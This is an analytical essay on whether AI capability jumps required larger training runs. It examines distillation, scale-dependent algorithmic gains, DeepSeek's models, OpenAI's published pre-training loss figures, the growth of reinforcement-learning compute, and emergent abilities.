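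DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the ability of Google's BERT model with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. That is a compute-equivalent gain of more than 30, counting only the smaller model. But someone had to train BERT first, so producing DistilBERT took 103% of BERT's compute in total. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but it doesn't let a developer whose largest run so far is 10²⁵ FLOP reach a new level of ability with another run of that size.

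For this reason Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. MIRI included them, reasoning that future developers will have existing models to learn from. Both choices are sensible for their purposes. MIRI's rate is suitable for estimating how soon a dangerous ability will spread, but not for judging whether the leading developers could do without more compute.

### Looking for the missing inventions

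Efficiency gains of several-fold a year compound quickly, and it is not obvious where they all came from. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and have broadly similar designs, yet at 10-fold a year, the methods behind the later model would be about a million times as efficient.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing gains by experiment. They set out to explain the 2024 study's total for 2012 to 2023, a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency.

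They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a system with an older version to see how much the newer part helped. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters; Transformers are the type of network behind nearly all current language models. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

The gains were small. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each block of processing instead of after it gave a gain of a factor of 1.87, and a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) gave 1.67. Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, gave 1.44 over the original encoding, and a newer activation function gave 1.17. Different schedules for changing the size of the training steps made almost no difference.

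The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from every change Gundlach and colleagues tested, including the move to Transformers from the older type of network, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was a factor of 7.9. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run far worse than a real Model T because the other parts don't fit the engine. Someone who tested parts this way would think each one mattered more than it did.

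They then added generous estimates from other research for three things they couldn't test well: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

### A gain that grows with the size of the run

Their explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger runs. To test this, they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the standard design for language before 2017, and it processes text one token after another. For each design, they fitted a scaling law to the part of the loss that training can remove:

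loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here C is compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The two exponents imply that this advantage grows in proportion to the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

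Most of the other inventions showed no such pattern. A Transformer with four later improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues found that another change, in how compute is divided between model size and training data, also matters more in large runs. They calculated this from published formulas instead of training models. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In their 2022 Chinchilla paper, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally. With 10²² FLOP, the first rule gives a model of about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, and the second gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. A model trained by the second rule can match the first model's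 loss with less than a third of the compute, and the saving is greater at much larger budgets.

The last step was to extend these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the trend for notable models had reached by 2023, though the largest runs that year used much more. At that level, moving from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, dividing the budget better gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, much closer to the 22,000-fold gain that needed explaining.

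The first two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Most of that gain is extrapolation, so it would be a mistake to quote 88% as the share of all real progress in AI.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the familiar yearly rates are misleading. Methods seem to improve by some factor every year partly because developers use more compute every year, which increases the benefit of a few old inventions. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think the gain over the decade could be as low as 20-fold, which would be less than the improvement in hardware.

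The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. The gain over ordinary Transformers doesn't grow, because it is 2-fold at both the start and the end. Someone who multiplies today's compute by the gain over LSTMs would therefore find large growth in effective compute over a period with no new algorithms.

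This suggests that better methods are more a reason to buy compute than a substitute for it. Such methods may also be hard to find without a lot of compute. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago group reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest ones needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

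Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were very small. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips that were already old. They extrapolated the curves to runs tens of thousands of times as large.

When extrapolating this far, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total gain with the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Their estimate of 3,360 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so that finding is less sensitive to this error than the total is.

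The LSTM's slope is also less certain than the Transformer's, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM scale better. But an earlier study of speech models found that Transformers had the steeper curve there too, which is some evidence that the difference is real.

The bigger gap in Gundlach and colleagues' work is data. They ran no experiments on it, partly because loss on one body of text is hard to compare with loss on another. Epoch AI's article cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers now filter their text heavily and train on material written by other models, often aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Some of this saves compute at any size of training run, but some only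 shifts the compute to the large model that writes the synthetic text.

Progress in training GPT-2 is a reason to take the point about data seriously. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so none of this came from abandoning LSTMs, and the later Transformer improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested are far too small to explain it. Training time can fall more than compute does, because better software can also make chips run closer to their rated speed. Even so, 700-fold is a large drop at a modest scale where gains are supposed to be scarce.

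### Did the laboratories get the methods they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless accept that progress has favoured large runs, and in an appendix they ask why. They compare two simple models, in which A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better methods always help in the first world, but in the second, an extreme case, they stop helping once A reaches T. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 takes capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it again to 1,000 adds nothing. If T then rises to 1,000, capability jumps to 1,000,000. A developer in the second world could have excellent methods but be unable to benefit from them until it gets more chips.

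Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the first model is wrong, but that seems too strong for an extrapolation from such small runs. They make the more useful point that laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for methods that work well at large scale than for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. The historical pattern might therefore reflect what researchers were looking for more than what there was to find. If compute stopped growing, they might start finding different methods, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent.

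The GPT-2 figure fits this reply quite well. People compete to train a GPT-2-sized model as quickly as possible, and they have found large savings. But their target is modest and fixed, and they already know it can be reached. Nobody has shown that the same effort could improve the best systems on a constant budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) is similarly cautious, and treats the past importance of such methods as only weak evidence that past rates of progress are a bad guide to the future.

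So scale-dependent methods explain how compute could have been necessary for the jumps so far, without showing that it had to be.

### What DeepSeek did and didn't show

People who argue against the need for more compute most often cite DeepSeek. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, whose pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the active parameter count given earlier. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for o1, but Epoch AI assumes that R1 used less compute.

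Epoch AI says this is not very surprising if methods improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from the output of other models. Over four months, a rate of 3-fold a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.4, a rate of 10-fold cuts it by 2.2, and MIRI's 60-fold cuts it by only 3.9. If R1 took a quarter of o1's compute, ordinary improvement in methods at the fastest of these rates could just about explain it. If it took a twentieth, something else must have helped, such as distillation, unusually good engineering, or waste on OpenAI's side. Outsiders can't tell which case is true without a figure for o1's compute.

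In any case, R1 came after OpenAI had shown that a language model could be trained to reason at length, so DeepSeek knew by January 2025 that this would work. Like V3, R1 therefore doesn't refute reading (b), that the first system to reach a level needs more compute than its predecessors.

R1 exposes a weakness in reading (a), the claim that nobody can reach a capability with less than a certain amount of compute using the methods of the day. In September 2024 OpenAI knew how to train a reasoning model and most other developers didn't, so the "methods of the day" differed between companies. A model's compute is only an upper limit on what the task required. If OpenAI could already have trained o1 with DeepSeek's budget, the requirement at that date was lower than o1's compute suggests.

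DeepSeek's later models improved greatly with little growth in pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 15% more than V3's pre-training. It scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used. Among the models for which MIRI had compute estimates, none released before R1 came out on 20 January 2025 had scored as high as 35. The comparison makes the later model look better than it should, because the compute figures leave out most post-training and the newer models use more compute for inference, but the improvement is still large.

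Efficiency gains like these don't stop the leaders from needing more compute, because leaders can use them too. If one company trains with 10²⁵ FLOP this year and methods become ten times as efficient by next year, a rival can then match this year's result with 10²⁴ FLOP. But the leader can apply the same methods to another run of 10²⁵ FLOP, or to a bigger one, and get further ahead. The compute needed for a given ability can therefore fall quickly while the largest runs keep growing.

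Reading (b) would fail if the leader broke its own record with another run of 10²⁵ FLOP. This could happen if new methods improved results enough at a fixed scale. According to Epoch AI's article, capabilities kept improving during the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

### Which kind of necessity is left

The yearly rates confirm that reading (c), on which any possible method needs some minimum amount of compute, is wrong if that minimum is anywhere near the amount developers use today. None of this evidence helps estimate a lower minimum.

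Reading (a) still holds, because it already allows the compute requirement to fall as methods improve. It only needs to specify whose methods count. For a company planning its next training run, these are the company's own methods.

Reading (b) also fits the examples in this section, since DeepSeek, DistilBERT and the record GPT-2 runs all followed systems that others had built first. Gundlach and colleagues' work adds some support by offering a reason why the leaders' best methods would have helped only in bigger runs. But reading (b) is about the systems that reached a capability first, so o1 is much harder to reconcile with it than R1.

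## Were the jumps of 2023 to 2026 made by larger training runs?

The jump to GPT-4 came with a much larger training run. The next jump, to models that reason at length before they answer, came mainly from a new kind of training, applied to base models that were hardly better than GPT-4 at predicting text. In 2026 base models began to improve quickly again, but it isn't clear how much of that came from larger runs rather than better methods.

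### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's results for programming tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had one of 4 minutes.

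OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute, but Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that it used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At their rated speed, those chips would have performed about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Chips in a large run are much slower than that, and at a third of the rated speed the total would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each main GPT model up to then had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-4 fits the claim that jumps need bigger runs about as well as any model could.

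The pattern broke in 2024. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published by Understanding AI that December, reports that the leading laboratories had released smaller models that did surprisingly well that year, but no bigger ones that were dramatically better than the best existing models. Anthropic had announced both a small Claude 3.5 Haiku and a large Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, but released only Haiku.

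The jump that did come was o1, whose time horizon of 40 minutes was ten times GPT-4's. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model it probably started from. Under the 2020 scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, 10% more pre-training compute would have lowered the loss by about half a percent, an improvement hardly anyone would have noticed.

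The figures for o1 are guesses, but those for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, are firmer. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, its score on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, this took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model, or roughly 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP based on the earlier figure for DeepSeek-V3. That is a lot of compute, but making a pre-training run 20% longer would be unlikely to produce such a gain.

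OpenAI also tried a much larger pre-training run. It released the result, GPT-4.5, in February 2025, and most people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

You's other estimates imply that the compute figure for GPT-4.5 that mattered so much to Mertens and colleagues, 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP (about 4 × 10²⁷), is probably too high. He thinks OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used at least 200,000 of them for about three months. A run four times as large would have needed 800,000 for three months, or 200,000 for a year. But even if the published estimate is 30 times too high, GPT-4.5 would still have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some six times the rough figure for GPT-4.

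GPT-5 followed in August 2025, with a time horizon of 3 hours. Another hundredfold increase would have meant about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, but Transformer reports that Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. You's explanation is partly that OpenAI needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments, so it couldn't sensibly give up so many for one run. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

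GPT-5 is the closest publicly known case to a counterexample to reading (b), the claim that the first system to reach a level needs more training compute than its predecessors. (o1 fits that claim, but only because it was GPT-4o plus a little extra training.) GPT-5 was considerably more capable than GPT-4.5 despite a smaller pre-training run, but outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning it had. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that its reinforcement learning may have used almost as much compute as its pre-training. If so, its total compute was about double its pre-training compute, and it exceeded GPT-4.5's total only if its pre-training run was more than about half the size of GPT-4.5's.

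### The eighteen months between GPT-4 and o1

GPT-4 could already make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in a company post that this led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning that later prompting or training draws out a latent ability of the pre-trained model. The first of these reasoning models, o1, appeared in preview in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4's release.

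Knowing a necessary condition for a jump doesn't tell us when the jump will come, and o1 is a good example. If a base model as strong as GPT-4 was necessary for o1, OpenAI had met that condition by March 2023 but still lacked the training method. Someone who followed only the size of training runs might have expected the jump in early 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, or in early 2025, when GPT-4.5 did, but o1 came out between the two.

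The delay may have come partly from the cost of running models, as well as from the time it took to find the method. A model that reasons at length generates many more tokens per answer, so OpenAI may have needed a base model cheaper to run than the original GPT-4 before the idea was practical. Giving the original GPT-4 the training that o1 received would help test this. If it came close to o1, OpenAI already had enough compute and lacked the method.

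A forecaster can't predict jumps by adding eighteen months to the date of each large run. DeepSeek, which already had o1 as an example, released R1 only a month after V3.

### What OpenAI's loss figures measured

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Laboratories usually keep such numbers secret, but Pachocki published them to argue that developers should agree on limits to how far the loss may fall before they get better at monitoring their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

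GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, sees little difference in loss on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a model from the end of 2025. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

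AI capability improved substantially over this period. The best score on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose from about 126 with GPT-4 to about 154 in late 2025. Lee's figures imply a time horizon of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, 90 times GPT-4's.

Anthropic replied to OpenAI in December with a more detailed comparison by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. His figures, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, compare the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

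| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3, the successor to o1 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. The nearly identical losses support Epoch AI's guess that o1 started from GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit based only on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

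The larger run did bring some improvement. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, without the reasoning training that o1 and o3 had. Some of that gain may come from better ordinary post-training, but the lower loss is evidence of a better base model. GPT-4.5 disappointed people because reasoning training had already produced larger gains with much less compute.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Kaplan reports almost no difference in pre-training loss between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140. 3.7 Sonnet came out in the same month as GPT-4.5 and scored 3 points higher. Willison (2025) quotes a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying Anthropic told him that it would not count 3.7 Sonnet as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and that training it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. So the smaller training run produced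 the better model, unless GPT-4.5 used even less compute than the reduced estimate above.

Epoch AI's trend data broadly fit this timing. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI says that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but April is five months before anybody outside OpenAI could use o1, so reasoning models can't explain all of the acceleration unless the fitted date is a little early. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The fourth covers work that had not been a focus of reinforcement learning, so the lack of strong evidence there is what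 we would expect if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

### Why a flat loss doesn't mean flat compute

Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its perplexity. The flat stretch therefore shows only that OpenAI's base models weren't getting much better at predicting this code. We can't infer from it how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

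It doesn't give the size of the pre-training runs either. According to the previous section, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls several-fold a year. At the low estimate of 3-fold, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's loss would have fallen about 20-fold between March 2023 and December 2025. If methods improved at that rate for this kind of text, OpenAI could have kept its models' loss near 0.90 with pre-training runs about a twentieth of the size. It may have used most of its efficiency gains to make models cheaper instead of better, which would make sense for a company that had to serve many users and wanted its models to produce long chains of reasoning.

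From 2023 to 2025 the best systems improved greatly, but the usual measure of what larger pre-training runs achieve hardly changed. This is hard to reconcile with the simple version of the claim, that larger training runs produce the jumps.

### The fall in 2026

Mowshowitz dates the end of the flat stretch to GPT-5.3, and describes a huge improvement in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than before. (The multiple is large partly because the earlier decline was so slow. When a slope is close to zero, a small error in it makes a big difference to any ratio based on it.)

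Pachocki associates fluent conversation with GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 and productive chain-of-thought reasoning with GPT-4's loss of 0.91. Below 0.8, he says, OpenAI's models developed "transformative capabilities" in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to solve problems that staff mathematicians had worked on for a long time. He expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, which makes it hard to predict abilities from compute.

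It is plausible but unproven that the lower loss improved the model's mathematics. Mowshowitz points out that everything about these models tends to improve at the same time. The model with a loss of 0.76 was newer, so it probably also had more or better reinforcement learning, and the o1 case shows how much that can improve mathematics at a constant loss. To isolate the effect of loss, we would want to compare two base models, one at 0.76 and one at 0.90, after identical post-training.

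The fall in loss could have come from larger runs, better methods or both. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation by its own AI systems. It doesn't say how much research and compute each contributed. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

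Anthropic's disclosures also suggest that the jumps came from better methods rather than larger training runs. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. These models greatly outperform GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, yet even the reduced estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is above 10²⁶ FLOP.

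The exceptions to "most" could be the models that set records, and Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that leap, quotes Anthropic as saying it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved to check that AI models hadn't given them significant help, but it kept the details of the advance secret. The same analysis suggests that Anthropic probably also scaled up its training compute, and cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that it enlarged or improved pre-training. These explanations are compatible, since a human discovery may have made a larger run worth paying for.

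If a record-setting Claude model of 2026 did take less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that is strong evidence against reading (b). A defender could still reply that the figure leaves out the compute used to train a larger teacher model or generate synthetic data. That would be a fair reply if Anthropic used either and didn't count it, and Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing the totals.

### Could the shape of the curve be an artefact?

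OpenAI's chart has few independent checks behind it, and there are several ways in which it could mislead.

One is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Mowshowitz is concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, and the newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts a file exactly as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token goes up by about 5%. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 on the new scale. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be an improvement of about 6%, and the chart would hide nearly all of it.

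(The 5% is an invented figure.) A correction like this could make the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o look bigger, but it wouldn't affect comparisons between models that share a tokenizer. Microsoft reported the loss of its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, and suggests that laboratories might avoid the problem by reporting bits per byte, because the number of bytes in a file doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

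The choice of data is harder to correct for. OpenAI admits that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what it trained them on. A milder version of this problem could affect newer models. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, or code that resembled its own, the loss on this test would fall faster than the models improved in general. The snapshot is also small, according to Mowshowitz. Its size is less of a problem for comparing models, since every model is tested on the same files and an unusually difficult file raises all their losses. But a small sample of one company's code may contain a narrow range of things to predict.

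Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI and compute, is concerned that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but thinks it possible. Microsoft's result is weak evidence against one kind of artefact, caused by test data leaking into the training set. MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft presumably didn't train on OpenAI's internal code, so a developer can apparently reach that loss without such a leak. The result doesn't cover losses below 0.8, where OpenAI reports the most dramatic abilities.

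The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 also can't be converted into a multiple of compute without knowing the lowest loss any model could reach. That minimum is above zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, but nobody knows how far above. The same fall could therefore represent different amounts of progress. It removes 16% of the total loss, but if 0.50 of the loss is unavoidable, it removes 37% of the part that a model could remove.

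I would trust the flat stretch more than the size of the later fall, were it not for one consideration.

The flat stretch begins at the step where the tokenizer changed, so GPT-4o may have been a better base model than it appears. The comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 doesn't depend on that step, and Anthropic found the same pattern in its own Sonnet models.

### Did the compute move somewhere else?

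People who think that jumps need more compute reply that developers kept adding compute after GPT-4, but put it into reinforcement learning, inference and experiments instead of pre-training. There is good evidence that this happened.

The clearest shift was to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says that pre-training once made up 90 to 99% of training compute. In 2025 it estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. The available figures for individual models fit a rapid rise, with reinforcement learning using less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for o1 and about 20% as much for R1-Zero. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts xAI's Grok 4 close to 100%, though that is one forum writer's estimate.

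Generating synthetic data also takes compute. According to Epoch AI, generating the training text for Microsoft's phi-4 with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pre-training budget, an unusually high share. Developers also train reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and the usual compute totals leave these out.

Transformer cites an estimate that inference takes up 44% of OpenAI's compute. Much of that serves customers and doesn't improve the best model. The other 56% covers training and experiments, which the estimate doesn't separate.

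OpenAI had enough chips to use many of them for work other than pre-training. An H100, the standard chip of 2025, is worth about three A100s by You's estimate, so repeating GPT-4's training run would take about 8,300 H100s for three months. That is less than 2% of OpenAI's 500,000 GPUs, if those were mostly H100s. OpenAI had far more compute than in 2023, and it clearly wasn't using most of it to pre-train models like GPT-4.

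The reply is right about where the compute went, but less convincing on whether the final models needed much larger training runs. Suppose that reinforcement learning grows from 10% of pre-training compute to 100%, while pre-training stays the same. Total training compute then grows from 1.1 to 2 times the pre-training figure. A jump in capability that came with this change would have taken ten times as much compute if we count only reinforcement learning, but less than twice as much if we count the total.

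The shift also can't continue at the same speed, because once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, it can't keep growing tenfold every few months unless total compute does too. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the acceleration from this shift might therefore be a one-time gain, worth less than a year of progress on the longer trend. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, offers a test of this, which is whether progress slows once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of training compute.

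Progress showed no obvious slowdown by the end of 2025. By Lee's figures, the time horizon grew from 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024 to about 6 hours with GPT-5.2 a year later, doubling about every 3.8 months. It doubled once in the four months between GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December, a similar pace, even though reinforcement learning had supposedly caught up by then. Individual measurements are too noisy to support a more precise conclusion. For example, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, runs from 5 hours to 66. Base models were also improving from early 2026, so we can no longer tell from continued fast progress whether the gains from reinforcement learning were running out.

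Supporters of the reply can explain any jump if they choose which compute to count after they have seen the result. If the pre-training run didn't grow, they can point to reinforcement learning. If that didn't grow either, they can say that the model used more compute to answer, or that the laboratory ran more experiments to find a better recipe. They can also say that an earlier run was already big enough and that its abilities were latent. Each of these explanations is sometimes true. But the leading companies' stocks of chips have grown throughout this period, so every new model has followed an increase in some kind of compute, and no jump could count against the claim.

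Pachocki treats reinforcement learning as a way of eliciting what pre-training has put into a model, whereas Kaplan emphasises that it can greatly increase capability while the pre-training loss stays the same. If a "latent" ability is any ability that later training can bring out, then every ability of o3 was latent in GPT-4o by definition, and pre-training is credited with all of them. To make the claim testable, one would have to say beforehand what a base model can be trained to do and how much further compute that would take.

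A testable version of the claim is that a model must have used more total training compute than any earlier model that scored lower, counting the compute spent on reinforcement learning, teacher models and synthetic data. GPT-5 would refute this if its total was below GPT-4.5's. A record-setting Claude model would also refute it if its total was below 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-4.5's was above that. OpenAI and Anthropic have the figures needed to decide both cases.

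The effect of inference compute can be tested separately by limiting o3 and o1 to the same number of tokens. If o3 still does better, longer thinking can't be the only reason for the improvement. The effect of experimental compute is the hardest to test, because even a complete record of a laboratory's trial runs would not show whether its researchers could have found the same method with fewer runs.

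## Does the amount of compute tell which abilities will appear?

When OpenAI started to train GPT-4, it could already predict how low the model's loss would be, but it could predict only some of what the model would be able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both kinds of forecast. For the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured how well each one predicted a body of the company's own code. It then fitted a scaling law

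loss = a × C^b + c

where C is compute, b is a negative number, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at any results from it, and the final loss was very close to the predicted one.

A low loss doesn't tell us whether a model can write a working program. So OpenAI also made forecasts for HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using the formula

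−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 1.6 for a small model, a typical pass rate of 20%. If more compute halves the left-hand side to 0.8, the typical pass rate rises to 45%, and a second halving raises it to 67%. OpenAI fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made separate forecasts for six groups of problems, sorted by difficulty. The forecasts were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

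However, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The formula uses the logarithm of each small model's pass rate, which is undefined if the model never solves the problem. The method therefore worked for problems that small models could already solve occasionally, but gave no forecast for those they couldn't solve, where a success would look like a jump.

OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that reversed. In the *hindsight neglect* task, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why this is tricky. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20 is a bad bet even if the person who takes it happens to win. But in the prompt's worked examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its outcome. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse on this task than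 smaller ones. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did better.

### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected many examples. As compute increases, the score on a task that tests such an ability stays near random guessing over several orders of magnitude, then rises well above it.

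| Ability | First model to show it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Gaining from chain-of-thought prompts on maths problems | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Beating chance on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Beating chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP |
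| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

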